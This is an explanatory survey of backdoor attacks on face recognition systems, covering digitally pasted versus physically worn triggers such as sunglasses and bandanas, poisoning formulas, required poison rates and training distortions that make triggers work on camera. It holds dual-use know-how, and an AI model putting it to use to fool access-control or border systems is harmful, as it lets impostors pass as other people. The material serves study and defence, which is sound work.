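# Physical-world backdoor attacks on face recognition: triggers implanted digitally and triggers used entirely in the physical world

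## What is a backdoor in face recognition, and what makes it physical?

Face recognition uses software to identify people from images of their faces. Phones and laptops use it to unlock, airports use it at automated border gates, and some employers use it to open doors. Current systems mostly use neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples rather than follow hand-written rules. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in such a network. The system recognises people normally unless a face appears with a particular trigger, such as a certain pair of sunglasses, in which case it mistakes the wearer for somebody else. Attackers can plant and use a backdoor entirely by editing image files. In a physical backdoor attack, they use real objects and real cameras for part of this process. Studies differ in which part that is, so "physical" has come to mean several different things.

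### One face through the system

*SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors across complete recognition systems, describes a typical sequence of steps. A camera captures a scene, such as a street or an office entrance. A first network, the detector, receives the picture at 640 by 640 pixels and returns a box around each face and the positions of a few landmarks, such as the eyes. The software then uses ordinary geometry to align the face, cropping, turning and scaling it until the landmarks sit in standard positions. This removes differences in pose that are unrelated to the person's identity.

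The next step is the liveness check, also called antispoofing. A second network takes the cropped face at 224 by 224 pixels and scores it as live or fake. This step is needed because a network that recognises someone in person will often recognise them in a photograph too. Unnervik (2024), in *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, points out that this is useful for tagging holiday pictures but would let a photograph open a door lock. A face that fails the check goes no further. Most liveness checks learn from large amounts of data, which makes them a possible target as well. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, warn that an attacker who slips malicious examples into that data can get a specific fake accepted as live.

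The third network, the feature extractor, does the recognition proper. It turns the aligned face, now 112 by 112 pixels, into an embedding: a list of 512 numbers. Training pulls the embeddings of one person's photographs together and pushes those of different people apart. When a person first registers, a step called enrolment, the system stores the embedding in a database. On later visits it computes a fresh embedding and compares the two. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, write the test for a match as

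$$\cos\big(f_\theta(x),\,y_{id}\big) > \delta$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the feature extractor with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is the new face image, $y_{id}$ is the stored embedding of an enrolled person and $\delta$ is the threshold. The cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and equals 1 when their directions are identical. The team set $\delta$ to 0.35 in their experiments on six networks. Other systems measure distance instead of similarity, so a match is a value below the threshold.

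*From Detection to Correction* (2025) distinguishes verification, where a phone compares a face with one or more stored images of its owner, from identification, where a system searches a database of many people for the one in front of it.

### Known faces, unknown faces and two kinds of error

Some face recognisers classify faces instead of comparing embeddings. These closed-set systems end in a classification layer with one output for each person in the training data, and they answer with the highest-scoring name. They suit only a fixed group of people, since a newcomer has no output. In an open-set system, the developers remove the classification layer after training and keep the embeddings, so the system can compare people who never appeared in the training data. *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (Voth, Dane and colleagues, 2025) notes that practical applications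 commonly use open-set systems.

Open-set systems are also trained differently. Embeddings from an ordinary classifier tend to crowd together, so a stranger's embedding can easily land near the wrong person's. Developers of open-set systems therefore use training objectives that force a wide gap between identities, and ArcFace is a common one. According to Unnervik, the vast majority of backdoor studies have attacked closed-set classifiers. Their results may not carry over to open-set systems, because a face with the trigger fools a closed-set system if it scores higher for the target than for the other names on a fixed list, whereas in an open-set system its embedding has to be close enough to a stored one to pass the threshold.

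Wherever the operator sets that threshold, the system will make two kinds of mistake. The false match rate is how often it accepts images of two different people as the same person. The false non-match rate is how often it rejects two images of the same person. A stricter threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second, so either rate means little without the other.

Ordinary users encounter both kinds of error. Chen, Shen and colleagues surveyed 80 volunteers, 73 of whom had used face recognition. Of those 73, 47.95% said a system had at some point mistaken them for someone else, and 80.82% said a system had failed to recognise them. The team takes this as a sign that the technology is less reliable than its vendors suggest, since many advertise accuracy above 99%. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts people who remember at least one mistake, not mistakes per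 attempt. Even at a false non-match rate of 1%, a person who unlocks a phone thirty times a day would expect a failure within a few days.

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants to cause a false match on demand without changing either error rate for everyone else.

### What a backdoor is and how it gets in

The term comes from computer security, where a backdoor is a piece of malicious code that, for example, lets an intruder log in with a secret password. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, carried the idea over to face recognition. In their definition the attacker picks a target identity, such as the chief executive of a company, and a key, which later authors usually call the trigger. The attack works if the network assigns inputs containing the key to the target with high probability, say above 90%, while it still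 performs well on ordinary inputs. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) gives the same pair of conditions in compact form:

$$f(x)=y \quad\text{and}\quad f(\tau(x))=y_t$$

Here $\tau$ denotes adding the trigger, $y$ is the person's true identity, and $y_t$ is the identity the attacker wants. The first condition keeps the backdoor hidden because a buyer who tests the network on ordinary photographs will see normal accuracy. Researchers measure the second condition with the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the system identifies as $y_t$.

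Open-set systems output embeddings rather than names, so a backdoor in them has to be defined by the distances between embeddings. Unnervik gives the example of an impostor, Mrs Balk, and a victim, Mr Atkinson. Without the trigger, the embeddings of two pictures of Mrs Balk are close together and far from Mr Atkinson's. Adding a checkerboard trigger to the corner of her picture moves her embedding close to his. The distance between them falls below the example's threshold of 0.25, and the system accepts her as him. This backdoor works for only one impostor, whereas in an all-to-one attack anyone who wears the trigger matches the same identity.

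An attacker can plant such a behaviour in several ways. Somebody with access to the finished network can alter its parameters, and a contractor who trains the network for a customer can interfere with the training. Data poisoning requires less access, because the attacker only adds or alters some of the training examples and the victim does the training. Opportunities for attack are easy to imagine, because many people handle the data and models. Unnervik describes a plausible chain in which one institution collects face images from the web and labels them automatically, a second trains a network on them, and a third downloads the network and uses it.

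Poisoned examples can carry false or true labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker labels a picture of Mrs Balk that contains the trigger as Mr Atkinson. In clean-label poisoning, every picture keeps its correct name, so the network must learn to associate the trigger with the target from correctly labelled faces.

Why would training on such data produce two behaviours in one network? Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the dirty-label case as a single minimisation problem, here in lightly adapted notation:

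$$\min_\theta\;\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)}_{\text{clean loss}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\theta,x'_j,y_t)}_{\text{attack loss}}$$

The loss $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong answers. The first sum runs over $n$ clean images with their true labels, and the second over $m$ poisoned images that all carry the target label. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the total as small as possible. The victim's software treats all the images as one labelled training set. The total becomes small only if the network names clean faces correctly and also gives the target's name for poisoned ones. The poisoned images show many different people, but they all contain the trigger, which the clean images lack. Associating the trigger with the target is therefore an easy way to make both sums small, at least when the network can readily detect the trigger.

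The share of the training data that is poisoned, $m/(n+m)$, is the poison rate. Some papers call it the injection rate. It is easy to miscalculate. Wenger and colleagues had 535 clean photographs and used 80% of them, or 428, for training. To reach a poison rate of 25%, the poisoned images must make up a quarter of the combined set:

$$\frac{m}{428+m}=0.25 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m=\frac{0.25\times 428}{0.75}\approx 143$$

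Adding 107 images, a quarter of 428, would give a rate of only 20%. The rate also depends heavily on the amount of clean data. The 143 images are a quarter of a small training set, while the 57 poisoned images that Chen, Liu and colleagues used in one of their attacks were less than 0.01% of a set of about 600,000. Both the count and the percentage are therefore needed to judge how hard the poisoning would be.

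### Putting a trigger on an image by software

The cheapest way to make a poisoned image is to paste a picture of the trigger onto an existing photograph. With the symbols slightly simplified, the formula that Le Roux and colleagues use is

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x \;+\; \alpha\,M\odot T \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,M\odot x$$

where $x$ is the original photograph and $T$ is a picture of the trigger at the same size. The mask $M$ has the value 1 wherever the trigger should appear and 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how solid the trigger looks.

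Outside the mask, the first term leaves the photograph unchanged. Inside it, the other two terms mix the trigger and the face. For example, a pixel on the cheek might have brightness 200 where the trigger has brightness 40. With $\alpha=1$, the new value is 40 and the trigger completely covers the skin. With $\alpha=0.2$, it is $0.2\times 40+0.8\times 200=168$, so the trigger appears only as a faint shadow. A mask that covers the whole image produces a diffuse trigger, such as a ripple across the face, while a small mask produces a patch. If the trigger is a pair of glasses, the software must first scale the picture of them and position it over the eyes.

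This formula does not capture how real glasses throw shadows, reflect lamps and turn with the head. *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2021) lists rotation, viewing angle, distance, lighting and camera noise among the factors that change a trigger's appearance. The system then crops and aligns the picture before the network receives it. A fixed mask and a fixed trigger picture include none of these changes unless the attacker adds them, so success with pasted triggers does not show that the attack will work in front of a camera.

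### Backdoors and two similar attacks

Backdoors resemble two other ways of deceiving a face recogniser, and the same accessory can serve in more than one of them.

An adversarial example fools a network that nobody has tampered with. The attacker searches, usually by a long computation, for a change to the input that makes the network give a wrong answer. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the network beforehand, during or after training, and can therefore choose almost any object as the trigger. Chen, Liu and colleagues contrast their attack with an earlier experiment on adversarial glasses, which needed a specially made pair for each wearer. Their trigger could be an ordinary pair from a shop, and would work for anybody who knew which pair to buy.

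The distinction between backdoors and adversarial examples is not always clear. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, compare backdoors to universal perturbations, adversarial patterns that each fool a network on many different images. The two still differ in timing, since a backdoor is typically introduced during training. Researchers also disagree about how to classify an attack in which an insider enrols while wearing a specially computed patch. Chen, Shen and colleagues call this a backdoor, while Le Roux and colleagues class it as an adversarial example because the network stays unchanged.

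In a presentation attack, the impostor shows the camera a false face, such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask. The attack works because the false face resembles the victim's. A backdoor trigger need not resemble the victim, and can be a moustache or a pair of reading glasses worn by a live person in front of the camera. Unnervik concludes that liveness checks are unsuited to catching all backdoor attacks, because they detect traces of paper, screens and masks, which may be absent. This reasoning is sound for everyday objects but less convincing for a large printed patch, which a liveness check might well reject for looking artificial.

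### Software or camera, twice over

In every backdoor attack, someone implants the backdoor and someone later activates it. Each step can happen in software or through a camera, which gives four combinations.

Raj and colleagues used software to paste 50 accessories, including sunglasses, bow ties, hats and fake moustaches, onto faces, both to poison the training data and to test the trained networks. The networks misclassified 99% of the triggered test images on average. "Physically realizable" in the title means that a person could wear such an object, but nobody did in the experiment.

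Chen, Liu and colleagues digitally pasted pictures of glasses onto training images, then tested the network on people wearing real glasses in front of a camera. Wenger and colleagues photographed volunteers wearing real objects, put some of the photographs into the training data and tested the network with others.

The remaining combination would be a network trained on photographs of people wearing real sunglasses and later activated by a picture of sunglasses pasted onto an image file. None of these studies tests it. It is possible in principle, since Unnervik notes that some services let users upload a picture instead of taking one live. But an attacker would have little reason to use it, because anyone who can edit the submitted image could usually have edited the training images too, without having to find and photograph volunteers.

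| | Activated by software | Activated through a camera |
|---|---|---|
| **Implanted by software** | Accessories pasted on for both training and testing (Raj and colleagues) | Pasted glasses in training, real glasses in use (Chen, Liu and colleagues) |
| **Implanted through a camera** | Hypothetical: real sunglasses in training, a pasted picture in use | Photographs of people with real objects in both (Wenger and colleagues) |

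Papers apply the word "physical" to more than one of these cells. Wenger and colleagues define a physical backdoor as one whose trigger is an everyday object that appears naturally in the training photographs, which belongs in the bottom right of the table. They also test pasted triggers in a side experiment. Chen, Liu and colleagues use "physical" for attacks in which only the activation involves a real object. The attack by Xue and colleagues falls between the two rows because they photograph people wearing real accessories, then use software to rotate, rescale, brighten and blur those photographs with noise while the network trains. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) uses the term for an attack in which every training label is correct.

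A person standing at a door camera normally can't edit the image, so only results from the right-hand column apply directly to that threat. The rows matter more to a defender who inspects training data, because a pasted accessory may leave visible seams that a genuine photograph lacks. The top right cell would suit an attacker best, since it requires neither volunteers to photograph nor access to the system at the moment of use, but the attack works only if a network that has only processed pasted glasses also responds to real ones.

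## Can a trigger added by software be set off by a real object?

A network trained only on pictures of sunglasses pasted onto faces can respond to someone wearing a real pair. Several teams have found this, mostly in small tests, and success varies widely with the object, the wearer and the camera angle. Suitable pictures are easy to find. Chen, Liu and colleagues took their images of sunglasses and reading glasses from the internet. But the network may learn the pasted picture, with its fixed lighting and angle, and fail to respond to the real object.

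### Pasting glasses onto faces

The team's basic method is the masking formula with $\alpha=1$, where the mask $M$ marks the solid parts of the glasses. The formula then shrinks to

$$x'=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot T$$

and the attacker labels the result as the target person.

Anyone who looks through the training data will see such glasses, so the team also designed a blended version that uses two values of $\alpha$. In the training images $\alpha$ is 0.2, which makes the glasses hard for people to notice. During the attack $\alpha$ is 1, because real glasses are fully solid.

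The same team's experiments with patterns spread over the whole image help to explain why a network trained on a faint trigger can respond to a solid one. The team blended a pattern of random coloured dots into 115 training images at $\alpha=0.2$, then tested the network with the pattern at different strengths. The attack worked better when the trigger was stronger than in training. Its success rate was 1.83% at a strength of 0.1, 53.74% at 0.2 and 97.43% at 0.5.

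For their main experiments, the team used the YouTube Aligned Face dataset, a collection of video frames cropped to the face. After dropping people with fewer than 100 images, they had around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They made the poison from images they kept out of the training set, and they assumed the attacker knew nothing about the network. The network was DeepID, a nine-layer closed-set classifier they trained from scratch. It identified 97.83% of clean test images correctly. They counted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85.

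With 57 poisoned images, solid pasted glasses of medium size succeeded about 90% of the time, whether they were purple sunglasses or black-framed reading glasses. Those images were a tiny share of the whole dataset but a much larger share of the target's images, because all of them carried the target's name. The average person in the dataset had about 470 images, so roughly one in ten of the pictures under a typical target's name was poisoned.

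Blending made the choice of glasses matter much more. Faint purple sunglasses of medium or large size succeeded more than 90% of the time with 57 poisoned images. Large black-framed glasses succeeded only 7.25% of the time with the same number, and medium ones 22.13% with 115. The black frames needed about ten times as many poisoned images to match the sunglasses, and with 577 every pair passed 90%. The team attributes the difference to sunglasses covering more of the area around the eyes, which makes it easier for the network to learn to associate them with the target. Accuracy on clean faces stayed between 97.50% and 98.00% throughout.

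When the team pasted different sunglasses or reading glasses onto the test faces, the network never identified anyone as the target. This helps keep the backdoor hidden, since people in other glasses don't set it off by accident. But an attacker's real glasses might also fail if they look too different from the picture used as the trigger.

### Fifty photographs of five people

To find out, the team used two real pairs of glasses, black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses. They photographed five friends in each pair from five angles, which gave 50 unedited photographs.

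The team found that the blended attack needed real photographs in the training data as well as edited images, so they tested one person at a time. For each test, they added to the training data 20 photographs of the other four friends wearing the same glasses, and between 0 and 180 faces with a picture of those glasses faintly pasted on. They then tested the network on five photographs of the remaining person wearing the real glasses, whose face it had never processed. Because the experiment implanted the trigger both digitally and physically, it can't show what the pasted images would have achieved alone.

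Two of the five people reached 100% success with the sunglasses once the training data held 20 real photographs and 20 edited ones. The other three stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images in all. The reading glasses worked less well, although everybody reached at least 20% with 80 poisoned images. These percentages are coarse because each person had only five test photographs per pair of glasses, so 20% means one photograph worked. Chen, Liu and colleagues still call this a severe threat because every person could fool the network from at least one angle. Their argument is fair for a camera that allows unlimited attempts, but weaker for one that locks after a few failures. Some successful photographs were taken from such extreme angles that they showed little more than the side of the glasses.

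Solid pasted glasses worked better than faint ones in the same mixed set-up, generally needing 20 to 40 poisoned images. But for one person wearing reading glasses, the attack succeeded at most 40% of the time, even with 200 poisoned images.

The team also attacked VGG-Face, a larger network already trained on clean faces. Only its last layer learned from the poisoned data, which made the purely digital attack harder. Solid purple sunglasses needed 230 poisoned images to reach 93.13%, and faint ones needed 1,154 to reach 95.12%. Real glasses worked about as well as they had on DeepID. One person in reading glasses reached 100% with 20 poisoned images, though 200 had not been enough on DeepID. Every run included the 20 camera photographs, so those 20 images contained no pasted glasses, and the result is evidence for physical implantation rather than pasting.

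The paper also reports a 100% success rate in the physical tests with only five poisoned images, a figure that is easy to misread. It comes from a different attack, in which the trigger is one entire photograph of a person. The team tested the attack with that same photograph and with copies containing slight random noise. The test shows that a network can memorise a picture, but it did not require a new photograph of the person.

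### Pasted and real objects compared directly

In a cleaner comparison, Wenger and colleagues pasted sunglasses and a bandana onto clean photographs and used only these edited images as poison, at rates from 0 to 0.4. They then tested each network on faces with the pasted object and on camera photographs of people wearing the real one. Averaged over five target identities, success rates with the real objects closely tracked those with the pasted ones, and both attacks worked. The team concludes that an attacker can poison with pasted triggers instead of photographs of real objects. In their main experiments, poisoning with photographs of real objects had given success rates above 90% for six of seven objects.

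This is the most direct evidence that a real object can set off a digitally implanted trigger, but it covers only two objects, both large and sitting directly on the face. The study had only ten volunteers, so the network had few identities to tell apart. The highest poison rate, 0.4, is also far beyond what most attackers could hope for, since they would have to add 400,000 poisoned images to a dataset of 600,000 clean ones.

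The photographs may also have been easy test cases for the attack. Xue and colleagues object that in an earlier version of the study by Wenger and colleagues, people faced the camera from a suitable distance and the test images closely resembled the poisoned ones. The objection has some merit, although Wenger and colleagues took their photographs both indoors and outdoors, against varied backgrounds.

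Their training method may also have helped the attack. Because their dataset was small, they enlarged it by flipping images, rotating them by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to 10% of their width or height. They did this to clean and poisoned images alike, so the network learned from each pasted object at several angles and positions. Developers routinely alter training images this way to improve accuracy, so a victim may unknowingly help the attacker.

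### What differs between the picture and the object

A real accessory differs from a pasted one in more than shadows and reflections. When the wearer steps back from the camera, the accessory covers fewer pixels. Alignment enlarges the face and anything worn on it, but can't restore the lost detail. Alignment also corrects the tilt of a head leaning towards one shoulder, but turning the head to the side changes the apparent shape of glasses and hides part of them. Glasses also slide down the nose, and a card held in the hand can appear anywhere in the frame.

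In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) measured how altering a trigger affects its success. They tested an existing backdoored network that could identify 2,622 people. Its makers had access to the original network, which an ordinary data poisoner lacks. They derived a square pattern from that network and retrained it on images with the square blended in at a fixed place. Pasquini and Böhme altered the square in one way at a time, blended it into one photograph of each person and recorded the network's answers. The unaltered square succeeded 89% of the time.

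Moving the square out of place and covering parts of it weakened the attack most. Shrinking the square weakened it far more than enlarging it, which is a problem for an attacker standing too far from the camera. Covering the centre or the upper left weakened the attack more than removing the same number of pixels at random, but covering the lower right did not. Sharpening or softening the square had almost no effect, while increasing its contrast or making it more solid strengthened the attack. Compressing the finished image as a JPEG file typically weakened the attack by less than one percentage point.

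Changes too small for the eye to notice never brought the attack's success rate below 50%. When a change did defeat the trigger, the network almost always identified the real person rather than a third identity.

Pasquini and Böhme then printed the square, mounted it on a rigid board with a handle and asked eight volunteers to hold it beside their faces in front of a webcam. The volunteers moved the board to match a red frame on the screen. For each position, the researchers also pasted the digital square onto a clean picture of the same volunteer, with the same rotation, size or shift, so that they could compare the two. The real and pasted triggers had similar success rates, so here too a real object set off a backdoor planted by software.

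However, the network was usually less confident when the square was real. For one volunteer, its confidence was lower even with the board in the ideal position. For another, its confidence was the same for the real and pasted triggers at first, but differed as the board moved. This did not affect the success rate, because the experiment counted the highest-scoring name however low its score. Some of these attacks might fail in a system with a minimum score, like the 0.85 that Chen, Liu and colleagues required. The red frame is another reason for caution, because an impostor at a door would have to place the trigger without it.

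The evidence on trigger position looks contradictory at first. Wenger and colleagues used editing software to move an earring around the image and trained new networks for each location. The attack weakened as the earring moved away from the centre of the face. In the other study, the square trigger worked more often on photographs where it did not touch the face.

A further result from Pasquini and Böhme largely explains this apparent advantage. The faces that the square did not touch were mostly small, and even the original network identified only 54% of these small faces correctly, compared with 97% or 98% of the rest. With no trigger present, the backdoored network misidentified 32% of the small faces as the target, compared with 3% to 6% of the others. Much of the advantage therefore came from the network's tendency to label faces as the target when it could not identify them reliably.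 The result is not good evidence that a trigger works better away from the face.

### Distorting the trigger during training

If differences in angle and lighting weaken a trigger, an attacker can try to include those differences in the training. Xue and colleagues built their attack on this idea. Before each round of training, their software takes every poisoned image and, with a probability of 50%, distorts it:

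$$p\cdot T(x+\delta)+(1-p)\cdot(x+\delta)$$

Here $x+\delta$ is a face with the trigger, $T$ is the set of distortions, and $p$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The distortions imitate five ways that real photos vary. The software scales the image to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its size for distance, and turns it sideways or up and down by as much as 90 degrees for viewing angle. It also rotates the image in its own plane for a tilted head, changes the brightness for lighting, and adds random noise for the camera. It leaves half of the images unchanged in each round so that the trigger still works under normal conditions.

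The team trained VGG-Face on 100 people with 100 images each. They stuck a black paper shape or a pair of black-framed glasses on the attacker's face and took photographs in two settings. In the simple scene, nothing interfered with the view of the trigger. In the complex scene, the attacker appeared under a variety of difficult conditions. They took 20 photographs per setting and repeated each attack with five different targets. The average success rates were:

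| Trigger | Simple scene, no distortion in training | Simple scene, with distortion | Complex scene, no distortion in training | Complex scene, with distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on the forehead, 6 by 6 cm | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Black-framed glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |
| Square on the chin, 6 by 6 cm | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |

Without the distortions, the attacks worked well in the simple scene and almost never in the complex one. Testing only the simple scene would have shown a success rate above 90% for the glasses and missed this failure. Using more poisoned images did not solve the problem. In a separate test with one target, 50 poisoned images, or about 0.5% of the training data, gave 90% success in the complex scene with the distortions and 15% without them.

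These numbers do not directly measure how well a pasted trigger carries over to a real one, because the poisoned images were photographs of people wearing the accessories. But even after training on real objects, the network missed them when the conditions changed. A network trained on a picture pasted the same way every time would presumably do no better. The results also do not separate the effects of angle, distance and lighting, so it is unclear which of these caused the failures.

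The method also requires control over what happens before each round of training, which an attacker who only adds files to a dataset does not have. Such an attacker could distort the images beforehand and submit several versions of each, but the experiment did not test this. Pasquini and Böhme had already suggested studying how far distortions at the poisoning stage could keep the attack from becoming less successful.

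### Triggers drawn by generative models

Image generators can also add variety, because they can draw a new pair of glasses for every photograph, fitted to the pose and lighting of the face, whereas pasting repeats a single picture. *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets* (Yang, La and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework that uses generative models to build the training images for physical backdoors automatically. *DiffPhysBA* (2024) does this for systems that recognise pedestrians rather than faces. It adds objects such as a purple bag to the pictures, using a pedestrian-recognition network to guide the generator so that the objects suit the low-resolution images typical of such systems.

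Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, tested real objects on faces. Their process for poisoning photographs has three automated stages. First, a language model proposes everyday objects that would look natural in the dataset, and the software keeps those an image generator can insert reliably. The generator then draws the chosen object into each photograph the attacker wants to poison. Finally, a model that can interpret images checks whether the object is there and fits its surroundings, and the software redraws any picture that fails.

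For an all-to-one attack on face recognition, the team used green glasses and bandanas as triggers. They poisoned 1% of CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of about 500,000 photographs of 10,575 people, and used it to train a network that outputs embeddings. They tested the network on edited images, on photographs of printed edited images, and on new photographs of people with the real objects. For comparison, they trained other networks on images with either a fixed picture of the glasses blended in or a checkerboard patch.

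| Trigger in the training images | Edited test images | Printed and photographed again | Real object on a face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated bandanas | 98.98% | 94.47% | 91.64% |
| Generated green glasses | 91.07% | 83.96% | 80.52% |
| Fixed picture of green glasses | 91.30% | 59.17% | 63.31% |
| Checkerboard patch | 84.79% | 58.08% | 68.78% |

The two rows for green glasses make the fairest comparison. On edited images, the generated and fixed glasses both worked about 91% of the time. When people wore real glasses, the network trained on generated glasses was fooled 80.52% of the time, and the one trained on fixed glasses 63.31%. Varying the training images therefore seems to raise the success rate with real glasses by about 17 percentage points. The highest figure, 91.64%, is for bandanas, but the team gives no matching result for training with a fixed picture and testing with a real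 bandana.

These percentages may overstate how well all the attacks work. Two other methods in the comparison, which alter images without adding a visible object, scored between 47% and 50% both on edited images and after printing. Such similar scores from two different methods suggest that an attack may score close to 50% even when it does not work. Testing a network without a backdoor would have shown whether this is true, but the results do not include one. If ineffective attacks do score about 50%, 63% is a weak result and 81% a moderate one, though the order of the methods stays the same.

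Generated triggers also worked less well when real objects took their place. In a separate experiment on recognising dog breeds, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to add red flowers to 5% of the training pictures. The attack succeeded on 95.65% of edited test images, but on only 65% of 100 photographs that contained a real red flower. Raising the poison rate to 30% increased success on photographs with real flowers to 89%. Success with real objects also depended on the quality of the edits. It was lower with older image-editing tools than with newer ones, and simple pasting did worse than generated triggers. The team expects the attack to become more effective as generators improve.

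Training on varied triggers probably makes the backdoor easier to discover. Chen, Liu and colleagues pasted in one specific pair of glasses, and the network did not respond to other pairs. A network that has learned from hundreds of different green glasses should respond to green glasses in general. The attacker no longer needs to find a close match for one picture, but any stranger wearing green glasses might match the target. Enough of these false matches could lead the operator to discover the backdoor.

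## What happens when the poisoned photographs show the real object?

If the poisoned photographs show people wearing a real object, that object can later fool the network almost every time, at least in conditions close to those of the photographs. Most of the evidence comes from Wenger and colleagues, who built what they describe as the first large dataset of such photographs. It is large enough to compare objects, networks and poison rates without the pasted images that Chen, Liu and colleagues used in most of their tests.

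### Ten volunteers and seven objects

The team recruited ten volunteers: six women and four men. Six were white, three Asian and one Black. The team photographed everyone without any accessory and then with each of seven ordinary objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, an outlined temporary tattoo, a filled-in one, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took all 3,205 photographs with one Samsung Galaxy S9. 535 were clean and 2,670 showed an object, about 380 per object.

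The imagined attacker uses dirty-label poisoning and does not know the network's internal workings. Assuming the attacker can photograph every person in the training data wearing the object makes the attack easier. A colleague who collects staff pictures for a small office might manage this, but a stranger would struggle.

The 535 photographs were too few to train a face recogniser from scratch, so the team adapted networks already trained on large public collections of faces. They used three common designs, VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet, which identified between 81% and 83% of faces correctly in their original task. The team gave each network a new final layer with one output per volunteer and trained only the last two layers on the new photographs. When none of the training photographs were poisoned, the adapted networks correctly identified 99% to 100% of the clean test photographs.

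For each object, the team randomly selected enough photographs to reach the desired poison rate, labelled them with the target's name and kept the rest for testing. Each of the ten volunteers served as the target in turn, and the team averaged the results so that one easily imitated person could not distort them.

The random selection makes the test easier than a real attack would be. Photographs from one session can look much alike, and a random split puts some in the training data and some in the test. The same ten people also appear in both. The success rates therefore measure how often the network responds to a new picture of a person and an object already in the training data, not whether a stranger could put on the sunglasses and pass as the target. Chen, Liu and colleagues always tested someone whose face was absent from the training data, which may be one reason their results were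 less consistent.

### Results for each object

At a poison rate of 25%, the three networks gave these averages, with the attack success rate first and the accuracy on clean photographs in brackets:

| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
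| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |
| No backdoor | 10% (100%) | 10% (100%) | 10% (99%) |

The figure in the last row is probably 10% because one in ten test photographs showed the target, whom a clean network identifies correctly. If so, an attack with no effect would still score 10%, and the earrings' 58% on ResNet50 would mean that the network misidentified about 53% of the photographs of other people as the target.

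Sunglasses were the best trigger overall, since they worked at least 94% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. White tape reached only 81% on DenseNet, where its results varied considerably between targets, so the team's claim that every object except the earrings worked more than 90% of the time is nearly right.

The team also describes the effect on clean accuracy as negligible. That fits VGG16, where the six successful objects lowered accuracy by two points or less, but not the other two networks, which both fell to 90% with dot stickers. Some of these backdoors are therefore only partly hidden, because an owner who checked either network on the clean test set of about 107 photographs would see around eleven mistakes instead of none or one.

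For comparison, Wenger and colleagues trained networks on photographs with a square pasted in by software and tested them with the same square. They report success rates of 91% on VGG16, 98% on DenseNet and 100% on ResNet50. The better real objects did about as well, so an attacker loses little by using something wearable, as long as the camera captures it clearly.

To see whether the owner could avoid the backdoor by training differently, the team varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, from 0.00001 to 0.1. For a sunglasses backdoor in VGG16, the learning rates at which the network learned to recognise clean faces well were also those at which it learned the backdoor. The loss on clean photographs, a measure of the network's errors, fell much as it did without any poison, so someone watching the training would have little reason for suspicion.

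A small test on objects other than faces gave similar results. The team used a yellow smiley sticker to backdoor a network that recognises nine kinds of object, such as backpacks and coffee mugs, and the attack's success rate levelled off at around 90%. This is weaker evidence than the face experiments because the clean pictures came from ImageNet, a public image collection, while the researchers photographed the stickered objects in their own surroundings. The network could partly have learned to tell the two sources apart rather than to detect the sticker.

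### The number of poisoned photographs

On VGG16, the attack success rate for the six effective objects rose quickly with the poison rate and then levelled off at 98% or more. Wenger and colleagues conclude that poisoned photographs need to make up between 15% and 25% of the training data, which means adding between 76 and 143 of them to the 428 clean ones. The success rate for earrings rose slowly and reached only 80% at a poison rate of 40%, by which point clean accuracy had dropped to 75%.

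Between 76 and 143 photographs is not many to take, but they make up a large share of the pictures labelled as the target. Each volunteer had about 43 clean photographs in the training set, so at a poison rate of 25%, roughly three quarters of the pictures labelled as the target came from the attacker, and nearly all of those showed somebody else. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' experiment with pasted glasses, the attacker's share was closer to one in ten.

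The high poisoning rate may be due to the small dataset rather than a requirement of using real objects. In Xue and colleagues' larger dataset, 50 photographs of people with a black square on the forehead were enough for the attack to work every time in the simple scene, though they tested only one target. Those photographs made up about 0.5% of the training data but a third of the images labeled as the target.

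### Poor images and a second phone

Cameras do not always take sharp pictures, so the team degraded the test photographs in software without changing the networks. They blurred the images, compressed them as JPEGs and added random noise, each at a range of strengths.

Sunglasses and bandanas kept working as triggers even when image damage noticeably lowered accuracy on clean faces. This is probably because of their size, since a large dark shape over the eyes survives blurring better than fine facial detail. A poor camera could therefore inconvenience ordinary users more than it hinders an attacker in sunglasses. With several of the smaller objects, the attack success rate fell along with clean accuracy.

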